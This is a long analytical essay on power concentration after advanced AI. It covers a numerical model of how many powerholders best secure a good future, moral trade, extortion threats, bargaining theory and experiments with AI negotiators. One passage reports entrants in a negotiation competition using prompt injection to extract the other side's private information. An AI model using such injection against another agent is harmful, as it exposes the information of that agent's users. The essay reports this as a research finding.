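China raises about half of the world's pigs, many of them in huge industrial farms, so factory farming doesn't show that autocracy would have done better. Plural societies have at least produced movements against it and some laws. The European Union banned the barren battery cage for hens from 2012, which would have been harder for a single country because farmers elsewhere could have undersold its own. Sentience Institute, which studied British abolition for lessons about animal farming, recommends that campaigners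 concentrate on changing institutions. The European ban fits that advice, but so far such laws have removed only a small part of the suffering.

Legislators have protected animals and young children, who never organised, so the strongest reading of Anderson, that moral progress requires mass resistance by the victims, can't be right. But progress has been much slower for animals than for children, perhaps because children have parents who vote.

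### What changes when rulers no longer need people

Whether past moral progress justifies optimism depends on what caused it. Forethought considers several explanations for the spread of liberal values. They may have spread in a single wave that could easily have gone differently, for instance if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal societies may have prospered because free and educated workers produce more, an advantage that would vanish once human labour had no economic value. Or countries may have adopted similar values to trade more easily and avoid war. None of these explanations gives reason to expect further progress after AI takes over most work.

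By contrast, if people learned something true about slavery, such as that slaves weren't content, the lesson could last because it didn't depend on the price of labour. But people acted on it late and under pressure, and Brown thinks slavery could have survived well into the twentieth century despite industrialisation. Knowledge alone would give a future ruler a reason to do right, but he might ignore it as easily as most eighteenth-century Britons did.

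Rulers felt pressure to reform largely because they needed other people's work and cooperation. Slaves could damage an owner's income by breaking tools or running away, and boycotts hurt Southern businesses. Alexander II feared a peasant revolt. A ruler whose machines grow the food and guard the palace would have no such fear, so movements could lose most of the leverage that made their arguments hard to ignore. The reforms in Denmark, and among the Quakers before they entered politics, are more encouraging because nobody forced them. But such examples are rarer and involved smaller sacrifices.

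The failures of autocrats may not carry over either. An honest AI would have told Mao how much grain he had, and a tsar with automated officials could have given the serfs land without asking their landlords to draft the charters. That supports Herd's view that ignorance and fear did much of the damage under past rulers. It is a weaker response to Harff's evidence, since genocide is usually deliberate. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay found in *Draining the Sea* (2004), a study of 147 wars, that governments often kill civilians to defeat guerrillas who depend on them. A ruler with overwhelming machines would rarely need to do this, but the machines would make it easier to kill a group he wanted dead for ideological reasons.

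People could design digital minds never to complain, and even to enjoy their servitude. Forethought thinks this might still be wrong, but there would be no runaways to reveal the mistake. Someone with power and no stake in their labour would have to investigate on their behalf, as a few Quakers did for people who couldn't petition Parliament. One useful test of a proposed arrangement is therefore how many powerholders could live well without the suspect practice. Even a thousand independent governments might have nobody in the position of Manchester's manufacturers if all their powerholders drew their income from the same digital workforce.

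## How many powerholders are enough: a model with numbers

A large group is more likely than a small one to include somebody with unusual but better values. Forethought tried to estimate how large the group needs to be, using a model it published in April 2026 and credits to MacAskill. It concludes that between 10,000 and a million powerholders would be best, if they differ about as much as randomly chosen living people do. The model's inputs are guesses, but its arithmetic is simple enough to show which inputs matter most.

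### Who would buy the distant galaxies

The simplest version of the model includes three of the four types of powerholder introduced earlier, leaving out destroyers. Promoters want to fill as much of the universe as possible with societies of diverse, flourishing beings. One rival might want to keep space untouched, while another might want to fill it with copies of himself. Easygoers might want the Milky Way to become a common-sense utopia but don't care much about what lies beyond it.

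Suppose an auction allocates the universe's resources after an intelligence explosion. Easygoers bid up prices in the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, but distant galaxies stay cheap, and promoters and rivals divide them. Nearly all resources are in these distant galaxies, so the model measures the value of the future by the promoters' share of them. If *B* promoters and *R* rivals have the same average budget, this share is *B*/(*B* + *R*).

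A future without promoters scores zero, even if the easygoers build a wonderful civilisation. This scoring is harsh, but it fits the earlier premise that good futures are a narrow target.

To find the expected value, suppose that each of *N* powerholders independently has a probability *p* of being a promoter and *q* of being a rival. Anyone who is one or the other has a *p*/(*p* + *q*) chance of being a promoter, so this is also the promoters' expected share whenever the group includes at least one such person. The probability that it includes none is (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ. The expected value is therefore

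*p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ).

The first part of the formula is a ceiling that depends only on how common promoters are relative to rivals. The second part is the probability that anyone bids for the distant galaxies, which rises towards 1 as *N* grows.

Forethought gives an example in which 1 person in 10,000 is a promoter and 1 in 10,000 is a rival. The formula gives an expected value of about 0.0001 for one powerholder, 0.01 for 100, 0.43 for 10,000 and 0.50 for a million. The expected value grows almost in proportion to the number of powerholders up to about a thousand, because each added person is another chance of getting a promoter. Beyond about 50,000, adding more people barely raises the expected value, though it makes the result more predictable. A group of 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing no promoter, while a group of 100,000 almost certainly contains several.

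### When nobody knows how rare promoters are

Forethought estimates the promoter rate by multiplying three guesses. It supposes that 0.1 to 50 percent of people are committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing the most good, as they see it. Of those, 10 to 50 percent would reflect in the right way. Of that group, 1 to 100 percent would have started with the right moral intuitions. The resulting promoter rate ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4.

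The last guess depends on how much people's starting points affect the views they reach. If careful reflection led almost everyone to the same view, the figure would be close to 100 percent, but Forethought doubts that reflection would do this.

Rivals may be about as rare as promoters, since both must care about distant places and always want more resources. If neither group is more than ten to a thousand times as common as the other, Forethought expects that adding powerholders will keep helping until there are somewhere between 100,000 and a million.

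The table compares its example with a calculation in which the rates are unknown. In that calculation, promoters and rivals are equally common, and their shared rate is equally likely to fall in any tenfold band between 1 in a million and 1 in 4.

| Powerholders | Expected value if both rates are 1 in 10,000 | Expected value if the rates are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
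| 100 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the rates are unknown, each tenfold increase adds roughly 0.09 until the number of powerholders approaches a million. Going from 20 to 200 is worth about as much as going from 2,000 to 20,000. This is why Forethought thinks preventing coups by small groups is especially important, compared with preventing more diffuse kinds of concentration such as growing wealth inequality. On these figures, cutting the number of powerholders from eight billion to eight million would lose almost no value. It would leave 999 people in every 1,000 without power, but the model doesn't count that as a loss.

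The bottom of Forethought's range may deserve less weight than the table gives it. Promoters are as rare as 1 in a million only if all three guesses are at their lowest. If the guesses vary independently, rates near the middle of the range, around 1 in 2,000, are more likely. With both rates at 1 in 2,000, a group of 2,000 has an expected value of 0.43, so fewer powerholders might be enough.

### Adding destroyers

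In the full model, the value of the future is zero if even one powerholder is a destroyer. If destroyers occur at a rate *d*, the probability that a group of *N* contains none is about *e*^(−*dN*), so the full formula is the earlier one multiplied by this probability.

Adding a powerholder to a small group is worth the risk because the group probably has no promoter yet. Its expected value is close to zero, so a destroyer would have little to ruin. Once the group is likely to have a promoter, each newcomer adds less expected value and puts more of it at risk. The expected value is highest when *N* is about ln(1 + (*p* + *q*)/*d*)/(*p* + *q*), where ln is the natural logarithm.

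Forethought's "wild guess" is that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers. If promoters and rivals are each 1 in 10,000 people, the formula gives these results for the two ends of that range and its midpoint.

| Destroyer rate | Best number of powerholders | Expected value at that number | Expected value with a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,500 | 0.19 | Almost 0 |
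| 1 in a million | 26,500 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 100 million | 49,500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The best number of powerholders changes only ninefold while the destroyer rate changes by a factor of 10,000. The harm from having too many powerholders changes far more. A million powerholders would be harmless if destroyers were extremely rare and almost certainly fatal if destroyers were common.

Forethought averages over its guesses and finds that adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000. A similar calculation, which combines the unknown promoter and rival rates from the first table with Forethought's range for destroyers, gives the highest expected value, 0.34, at around 20,000 powerholders. With a million powerholders, the expected value falls to 0.22.

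However, these figures assume that a lone destroyer could succeed. Forethought thinks this is rather unlikely, because other powerholders would probably notice the danger and prevent it. If there is only a 10 percent chance that one person could ruin everything, the best number of powerholders in the calculation with unknown rates rises to about a million, with an expected value of 0.47. Giving power to all eight billion people alive would be worth 0.45, compared with 0.36 for giving it to 10,000. So whether the best number is closer to 10,000 or to a million depends largely on whether one person could do such damage.

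### When rivals are common

The model supports having many powerholders only if rivals are not much more common than promoters. If 1 person in 10,000 is still a promoter but 1 in 10 is a rival, the ceiling falls to about 0.001. One powerholder gives an expected value of 0.0001, ten give 0.00065, and fifty give a value within 1 percent of the ceiling. Adding even a billion more would make almost no difference, because promoters would remain a tiny minority of the bidders.

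If there were instead ten promoters for every rival, the ceiling would be 0.91. Once there are many powerholders, the ratio of promoters to rivals therefore matters more than the number of powerholders. Nobody has measured this ratio, and today's attitudes are a poor guide to it because people have not had to decide how to use resources on the scale of a galaxy.

Many of today's easygoers could become rivals. Most people now care little about distant galaxies, but Forethought suggests several ways this could change. People might reflect on their values and discover they want more. They might satisfy all their modest wants and have only unlimited ones left. Technology might also let one person benefit personally from enormous resources, for instance by running billions of copies of himself.

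In that world, the argument for many powerholders would have to rest on shared goods instead of rare promoters. Rivals who want different things might also all care a little about the same good, which could be worth funding together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* argues that joint funding is most likely if power is widely distributed and a government can tax people for the goods they vote for.

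### People who think alike, and people with unequal shares

In the formula, *N* is the number of people whose values vary independently, which can be much smaller than the number who hold power. Suppose 10,000 party members run the world but belong to ten factions, each with a single set of values. If promoters and rivals are each 1 in 10,000, the expected value is 0.001, the same as for ten people. It would be 0.43 if all 10,000 members' values varied independently. Forethought expects this problem to be milder if power passes to everyone who owns capital than if a small group seizes it.

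The way people gain power can also change the rates. A takeover might favour people with a grand vision for the universe, since they have more to gain from one than easygoers do. This would make both promoters and rivals more common, so a smaller group would be enough to include one of them. But if the visionaries willing to seize power are mostly rivals, the ceiling would fall.

Unequal wealth doesn't change the promoters' expected share if how much people own is unrelated to their values, though it makes the actual result harder to predict. A promoter of modest means could even buy most of the distant galaxies if nobody else wanted them. The expected share changes only if one type is richer on average than another. If promoters and rivals were equally common, but rivals owned ten times as much on average because they had competed harder for it, the promoters' share would be about 9 percent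 instead of half.

### Separate shares and binding votes

The auction matters as much as the number of people. Promoters do well in the model because easygoers let them have what easygoers don't want. They would do worse under an elected world government that made one plan for the whole universe, because easygoers would outnumber them in every vote. If the majority banned settlement beyond the Milky Way, perhaps because it sounded dangerous, the value would be zero whether a thousand or eight billion people voted.

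John (2025) defends a kind of democracy that would avoid this. Decisions would depend on how many people care about something and how much they care, so a majority could not eliminate an unusual value. He compares this to a real-life moral parliament, in which every moral theory has a seat, which would guard against a wrong theory taking control of everything. An auction achieves something similar for galaxies, since someone who cares intensely about distant galaxies can give up her claim to a nearby one.

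Binding votes do have one advantage, because a destroyer with one vote among billions can't do anything alone. So the estimates for destroyers apply to people who each control their own resources, and aren't an argument against letting billions of people vote on common rules.

Applying the model to a proposed arrangement means counting the people or bodies that can each decide how to use a share of distant resources. A federation of thirty governments counts as thirty if each government makes that decision for its citizens, and as fewer if the governments think alike. It could count as billions if each government instead gives its citizens shares that they may spend or trade as they like. An early sign of failure would be citizens needing an official's approval for any unusual use of shares they still formally own.

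### If a modest future is nearly good enough

Diminishing returns could strengthen the case for variety, as Forethought expects, because the first resources promoters control would then matter more than later ones, and it would be more important to avoid having no promoters at all. With a promoter rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of having at least one rises from 63 percent with 10,000 powerholders to over 99 percent with 50,000. That increase is worth having even though the promoters' average share barely grows.

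But diminishing returns could also weaken the case, because a future run entirely by easygoers might no longer be worth close to zero. Suppose it is worth 0.9, and promoters' use of distant galaxies accounts for the remaining 0.1. If promoters and rivals are still 1 in 10,000 and destroyers 1 in a million, the best number of powerholders falls from about 26,500 to about 12,000. If more than about 1 person in 90,000 is a destroyer, a single powerholder is best, because each added person might destroy a future already worth 0.9 and could raise its value by at most 0.1.

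This result depends on the single ruler being a randomly chosen person, who would almost certainly be an easygoer. Someone who had won unchecked power by force might be very different. Even so, a person who thinks a kind and prosperous civilisation around a few stars would be nearly ideal can't assume that thousands of powerholders would be better in this model. She would first need to know how likely it is that one of them could destroy that civilisation.

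### Whose values count as correct

Forethought uses "correct" values to mean those that its article's writer would endorse on reflection, so a reader with different values would classify people differently. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* gives the example of a superintelligent Taoist and a superintelligent Confucian who each examine themselves and the world and see no reason to change. If they would create meaningfully different futures, each might classify herself as a promoter and the other as a rival.

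They could still agree on how many powerholders there should be. Swapping the labels "promoter" and "rival" swaps *p* and *q* but doesn't change their sum. The best number of powerholders depends only on this sum and the destroyer rate, so it is the same for both of them. But they would disagree about how good the result is. If there were nine Confucians for every Taoist, and nobody else wanted the distant galaxies, a large group would give the Confucian an expected 90 percent of the achievable value and the Taoist 10 percent.

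That agreement holds only among people who care about distant resources. An easygoer gains little from extra bidders for faraway galaxies, and each extra bidder might be a destroyer, so she would prefer fewer powerholders if she could be sure they would leave her alone.

Forethought believes the best number is higher than its models suggest, partly because the models leave out the earlier objections about legitimacy and selection. It also warns that its results are very sensitive to its guesses about rates. The figures of 10,000 and a million are therefore weak evidence against giving power to billions of people. The case against leaving power with twenty people is stronger, because it requires only that promoters be rare, that rivals not vastly outnumber them, and that most of the achievable value lie beyond what easygoers want.

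## Bargaining between rival values, and what AI adds

The auction in that model works because easygoers and promoters want different galaxies. More generally, powerholders who disagree about morality can often make a deal that each prefers to acting alone. If such deals were easy, even a small minority with good values could greatly improve the future. But some powerholders might do better by threatening the others, in which case having many powerholders could be worse than having one.

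### How opponents can both gain

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to help people in poor countries and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty. With a small sacrifice, Paul gets several hundred more dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

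Moral trade is possible even when people want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, two colleagues are each about to give $1,000 to a campaign, Rebecca against a gun control bill and Christopher for it. The donations would largely cancel out, so they give the money to Oxfam instead. This can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, so that the two donations together are equivalent to $500 for their own side. Both should still prefer giving $2,000 to Oxfam if they value a dollar for Oxfam more than 25 cents for their campaign.

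Rival groups can also compromise instead of fighting. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it. Each side has an even chance of winning outright and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so fighting is worth 50 on average. They could instead agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. The Center suggests that each side might value this result at about 60. However, a side with more than a 60 percent chance of winning would reject these terms. As power becomes more concentrated, the strongest side has less reason to compromise.

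Some real deals have a similar structure. In 1987, Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia protected land in the Amazon. Pelc (2025) notes in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that more than 140 such swaps have followed. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped supporters of Al Gore and Ralph Nader exchange votes across state lines, so that votes for Gore were cast in states where they might decide the result. But Ord finds strikingly little trade based on moral differences compared with trade based on ordinary tastes.

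### Dividing the galaxies

Trade could matter most in space. In an example from Forethought, most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way, the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, and both get nearly everything they want. If the utilitarians started with a 1 percent claim to each galaxy, trading away their claim to the Milky Way could increase their holdings almost a hundredfold, and the majority would lose nothing it cares about. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some moral agreement combined with this kind of trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future.

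The utilitarians can make this deal only because they own something the majority wants. Under a single ruler who cared only about the Milky Way, they could ask for the empty galaxies but would have nothing to offer in return. He might give the galaxies away out of kindness, or refuse because he found the utilitarians' plans distasteful.

Trade also makes a small initial share far more valuable. In this example, a 1 percent claim gives the utilitarians almost everything, and raising it to 2 percent adds hardly anything. Someone who doesn't know which values are correct therefore has a reason to want many views to start with a little power, rather than gamble on one ruler having the right view.

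Two parties with linear values have much less to gain. Suppose each controls one galaxy. One wants to fill it with pleasure and the other wants to fill it with freedom, and neither values what the other would build. Without a deal, each gets a value of 1. Their best deal would be to fill both galaxies with a society that is extremely blissful and free. If this hybrid gave each party 99.999 percent of the most it could get from a galaxy, each would end up with just under 2. Neither can do better than double, because there are only two galaxies.

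A less perfect hybrid brings a smaller gain. If it achieves a fraction *h* of what each party most wants, each gets 2*h*, so the deal is worthwhile only if *h* is above one half. With linear values, *h* may often be lower than that, since the best use of resources on one view could be nearly worthless on another. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* adds that a hundredfold gain from hybrids would require something nearly ideal for 100 value systems at once, which probably doesn't exist in most cases.

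People with similar values may have less to trade than people with very different ones. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. Annie and Bob want the same temples for incompatible uses, so each could probably gain more by trading with Claudia. When judging how varied a group of powerholders is, it therefore helps to ask whether they care about different things or only disagree about what to do with the same things. They may also differ in how soon they want resources or how much risk they accept. A claim to a distant galaxy could be risky, for example, because nobody may know in advance whether aliens already occupy it.

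The outcome also depends on how many of the people who want distant galaxies have good values. People who want distant galaxies are rare today and unusually likely to be altruistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if 1 person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences when the bargaining happens, about 1 in 100 people with roughly linear values would have them. This higher share would shrink if growing wealth turned many easygoers into rivals.

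When people bargain could matter for the same reason. If they still lack comfort and security, they might give up their claims to distant galaxies in exchange for them. They might want to keep those claims if they bargain after becoming rich.

Majority votes can also block trade, because a majority can ban what a minority values most without finding out what the minority would have offered in exchange for keeping it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters could argue that these drugs are the best things money can buy.

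### Threats

What each party gets from a deal depends on what would happen without one. The mathematician John Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) that two rational bargainers would choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over this default. Suppose Alice and Bob have to divide 100 galaxies, each values every additional galaxy as much as the last, and neither gets any unless they agree. The product is largest when each gets 50.

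Now suppose Alice can commit to creating something Bob hates if they don't reach a deal. This would be as bad as losing 40 galaxies for him and 10 for her. The default is now −10 for Alice and −40 for Bob, and Nash's solution gives Alice 65 galaxies and Bob 35. She gains 15 galaxies from the threat without carrying it out.

The post *Gains from trade* observes that if two civilisations can interact only by sending safe and simple goods through a regulated wormhole, it is clear what happens if they make no deal. Powerholders who share a world can also hurt each other, so they can compete to make the no-deal outcome worse for their opponents.

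Not all hard bargaining is extortion. A person who refuses to sell a galaxy leaves others no worse off than if she had never existed. But Alice is extorting Bob if she threatens to mistreat animals he cares about unless he pays her. Whether or not he pays, he will think the world is worse because she is in it. Some cases are harder to classify. Ord worries that a person who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. He expects people to stop offering such payments if they see that the payments make things worse. That would solve the problem with meat, but Bob can't make Alice stop by refusing to deal with her.

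Extortion could ruin the future even if powerholders seldom carried out their threats. Suppose they used 1 percent of all resources to carry out threats and the other 99 percent well. If each unit of resources could produce 100 times as much bad as good, the future would be slightly worse than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how executed threats would affect the future on different moral views, assuming the threats used up a small but meaningful share of resources. The table summarises their conclusions about whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future.

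| Correct moral view | With executed threats | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Net value levels off, and bads don't weigh much more than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Net value levels off, and bads weigh much more than goods | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Goods and bads level off separately, or only goods do | Unlikely, and the future may be worse than nothing | More hopeful |
| Value is linear, and bads don't weigh much more than goods | Uncertain, and unlikely if rivals want incompatible things | Still unlikely if rivals want incompatible things |
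| Value is linear, and bads weigh much more than goods | Unlikely | Still unlikely if rivals want incompatible things |

Only the first view in the table is fairly safe from threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifice. They also point out that people with the correct values may be less willing than others to make threats. If so, those people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

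The risk of extortion is a reason to favor concentrated control, since a single ruler has no equals who could extort him. This argument should appeal most to people who think suffering matters much more than happiness. But a cruel ruler can cause suffering without any strategic reason, and a small group of rulers might have both problems, with enough rivals for extortion and too few kind members to restrain the others. A central body with power over everyone might punish extortion, though Forethought doubts that such a legal system would necessarily be stable or acceptable to everyone.

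Potential victims could also try to make threats harmless. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018), Tobias Baumann suggests that an AI negotiator could have the additional goal of preventing some harmless event, and care about it as strongly as its owner cares about preventing real suffering. An extortionist would then threaten to cause the harmless event, and nobody would suffer if he did. For this to work, he must believe that the negotiator really cares about the harmless event, and the event must be at least as easy to threaten as the suffering.

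Researchers have published little on threats, partly because they fear that attention to the subject could make threats more common. Nobody can say with confidence how large the problem would be. One warning sign would be powerholders spending resources on capabilities useful only for harming what others care about.

### Why deals fail

Many worthwhile deals never happen because it takes too much time, effort or money for people to find each other, agree on terms or check compliance. AI should make this easier. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes AI agents that find partners, negotiate and verify deals on people's behalf. According to *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on AI agents in markets, such agents could dramatically reduce transaction costs, but results will depend on how capable the agents are.

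Moral trades have another problem, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul would have kept eating meat without their deal, but even Paul can't be sure of that, and no contract can settle it. An AI that could accurately predict what he would have eaten otherwise would help, but both friends would have to trust its prediction.

People also hide how much they want a deal to get a better price. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that this can prevent worthwhile trades even when negotiation costs nothing and both sides are perfectly rational. Suppose a seller owns something that is worth *c* to her and *v* to a buyer. Each knows only their own value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They should trade whenever *v* is greater than *c*. If they always did, the average gain would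 be 1/6, counting cases without a trade as zero.

Suppose the buyer and seller each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer has a reason to write a price below his true value, *v*, and the seller has a reason to write one above hers, *c*. In one equilibrium, over the range of values where trade can occur, the buyer writes 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller writes 2*c*/3 + 1/4. They therefore trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4.

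If *d* is the amount by which *v* exceeds *c*, its probability density is 1 − *d*, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. Dividing this by 1/6 gives 27/32, or about 84 percent of the possible gains. The two miss about 44 percent of worthwhile trades, but only those that would have gained them least.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can do better on average if both parties are free to walk away and nobody subsidises them. If the buyer paid only *c* and the seller received the full *v*, neither could gain by lying, but somebody else would have to pay the difference on every trade.

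More intelligent negotiators wouldn't remove this obstacle, because the proof already assumes that both sides reason perfectly. AI could instead help by letting people prove what they want. If a buyer's AI could reliably show that he valued a galaxy at only 0.3, he would have a reason to let it do so, and sellers would suspect that buyers who offered no proof were hiding a higher valuation. But powerholders would have to let rivals examine their minds, and the rivals might use what they learned to choose more effective threats.

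Having more traders also helps. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, found that the share of potential gains from trade that is lost falls at least roughly in proportion to the inverse square of the number of traders. Ten times as many buyers and sellers would reduce that share to about a hundredth of its previous size. This favours a thousand powerholders over two when they are trading separate galaxies. It doesn't apply to deals that need everyone's consent, where each additional person might hold out for more.

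The last obstacle is that people break promises. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, a person should break a deal once she has got what she wanted from it, if she would face no punishment or harm to her reputation. Promoters who think this way might struggle to find partners. Forethought expects superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, for instance by letting both parties give a shared AI instructions that neither could later change. But the same technology would let Alice commit to carrying out a threat. Powerholders would therefore need a way to make promises binding without making threats binding.

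### Experiments with AI negotiators and mediators

Early experiments suggest that people with stronger AI get better deals. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. The models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic randomly assigned some people Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus got sellers and buyers prices that were roughly two or three dollars better per item, when a typical item cost less than $20. People with Haiku rated their deals about as fair as people with Opus did, so they apparently didn't notice the disadvantage.

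Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The Automated but Risky Game*. They had language models negotiate the sale of 100 real products, with one model acting for the buyer and another for the seller. Some models got much better results for their users than others. The models also made mistakes a careful person would not make, such as exceeding the buyer's budget.

An AI's success in negotiation depends on its instructions as well as the strength of the model. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues held an international competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used prompt injection, which means inserting instructions to the other side's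 AI into the conversation. This could expose private information, but only that of the side with weaker defences.

AI markets can also fail in ways that have little to do with bargaining skill. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when searching was easy, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. If powerholders' agents behaved this way, control of galaxies might depend more on who proposed a deal first than on whose offer was better.

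AI has had some success as a neutral mediator. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a system to write statements that groups with differing political opinions could endorse. It drafted a statement from their written views, then revised it in response to their criticisms. The research involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. However, the groups were only trying to agree on a statement, which is easier than giving up resources.

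None of these experiments involved large stakes or moral trade, and better models may already have overcome the specific mistakes. The advantage of a stronger model is more likely to persist, since it depends on the gap between the two sides' models. Anyone assessing an arrangement should ask whether all powerholders can use negotiators of the same quality. Satisfaction surveys wouldn't reveal a difference in quality if people can't tell when they got a bad deal. A better check is to have the same agents negotiate test cases, swap sides, and compare the results.

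### Bargaining in place of rules

If AI made bargaining almost free, people could settle among themselves many disputes that now require a government. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could reach an efficient private deal if bargaining cost them nothing. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier applies this idea to a world in which everyone has a loyal AI agent. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

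In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's AI agent plans a route through a street where a child has asthma. The residents' agents ask for a fee, and the truck's agent either pays it or chooses another route. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach a hospital, the agents drop the price for her at once. The agents of 10,000 poor residents could form a coalition within moments and name a single price for accepting a factory's emissions. Today, organising so many people would cost too much, so the factory's owners can ignore them.

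Deals that need many people's consent are harder because any one of them can block the deal, as when one homeowner demands an absurd price from a developer. Krier suggests that each owner privately state the lowest price they would accept, and that software use these figures to make one offer that pays every owner the same. An owner who overstates their figure then risks ruining the deal. But if every owner has to agree, the highest figure sets the price for all of them, so an owner who expects to have the highest figure still has a reason to exaggerate. Krier also proposes taxing people on the values they claim, which would make exaggeration expensive.

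Unequal starting positions are a more serious difficulty, because the initial rights can decide the outcome even when bargaining is free. Suppose a farmer has $10,000 and would give up as much as half of it to prevent pollution from a factory. If his wellbeing rises with the logarithm of his money, he would need $10,000 in compensation to accept the pollution. The factory would gain $8,000 by polluting. If the farmer has a right to clean air, compensating him would cost the factory more than it would gain, so the air stays clean. If the factory has a right to pollute, the farmer would offer at most $5,000, which is less than the factory's gain, so it pollutes.

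Krier accepts that starting rights affect results and wants democratic institutions to set them. He would let people decide some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of payments. He would also have governments or charities provide agents for those who can't afford one. He expects the gap in quality between people's agents to be small, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Readers of the essay whose comments the Cosmos Institute published were less sure. One worried that people with stronger agents could cheat the payment system and bribe whoever enforced the rules. Anthropic's market supports the worry that unequal agents lead to unequal deals, although it didn't test cheating.

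Another reader pointed out that some transaction costs are useful. Employers can treat the effort of writing a job application as a sign of interest, but they lose that signal when AI can write thousands. Moral trades might have a similar problem if AI agents could invent endless moral objections for their owners and then demand payment to withdraw them.

Starting positions would matter even more under concentrated control, since twenty rulers who needed nothing from anyone else could let everyone else bargain freely and still give up almost nothing. The rulers' promises would also be unreliable. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that people with political power can't credibly promise not to use it later, because no higher authority can enforce the promise. Krier replies that public records and automated audits would give rulers more to lose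 by breaking their word. This could restrain a government that might lose an election, but a ruler with automated police could ignore the audits.

The best way to judge a proposed system of bargaining is therefore to look at what each person would keep if every negotiation failed. If most people would keep nothing, easier bargaining won't help them much.

### What people refuse to sell

Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election about deals in which supporters of opposing causes agree not to fund them. Large majorities were open to such deals, though many people object to putting a price on their moral beliefs at all. Respondents were more open to deals about donations to political parties than to campaigns about abortion, and people with stronger views were less willing. The main worry was that the other side would break its word, followed by discomfort at treating beliefs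 as something to trade. When Pelc told some participants that members of Congress trade votes, those participants became less willing to make such deals.

These results are encouraging for moral trade, but redirecting a donation is a much smaller concession than giving up a holy place. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied how Israeli settlers and Palestinians responded to proposed peace deals. Among people who considered the disputed issue sacred, adding money to a deal increased opposition and support for violence. Opposition fell when the other side also gave up something it held sacred. An AI negotiator that raised its cash offer until the other side accepted could make a conflict worse. It might do better with a deal like Rebecca and Christopher's, in which both sides make a moral concession and neither is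 paid.

Some powerholders would refuse to trade no matter how much negotiation improved. One who believes that God forbids settling other planets may not sell her claim to them at any price, and if she can veto settlement, everyone else's deals to settle them fail too. If each powerholder instead controlled a separate share of space, she could keep her own galaxies empty while others used theirs.

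Refusing to bargain can also protect people from extortion. If Alice knows that Bob will never pay someone to stop mistreating animals, she gains nothing by threatening to mistreat them. But she has to believe this before she commits to the threat. If she expects him to give in and he refuses on principle, she may carry out the threat to protect her reputation, and the animals will suffer as a result.

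## Who pays for what everyone values a little

People who would spend almost everything on themselves may still care slightly about distant strangers or animals. If billions share that concern, they may all prefer that everyone contribute, yet each may refuse to contribute alone. This is the problem of paying for moral public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contributed.

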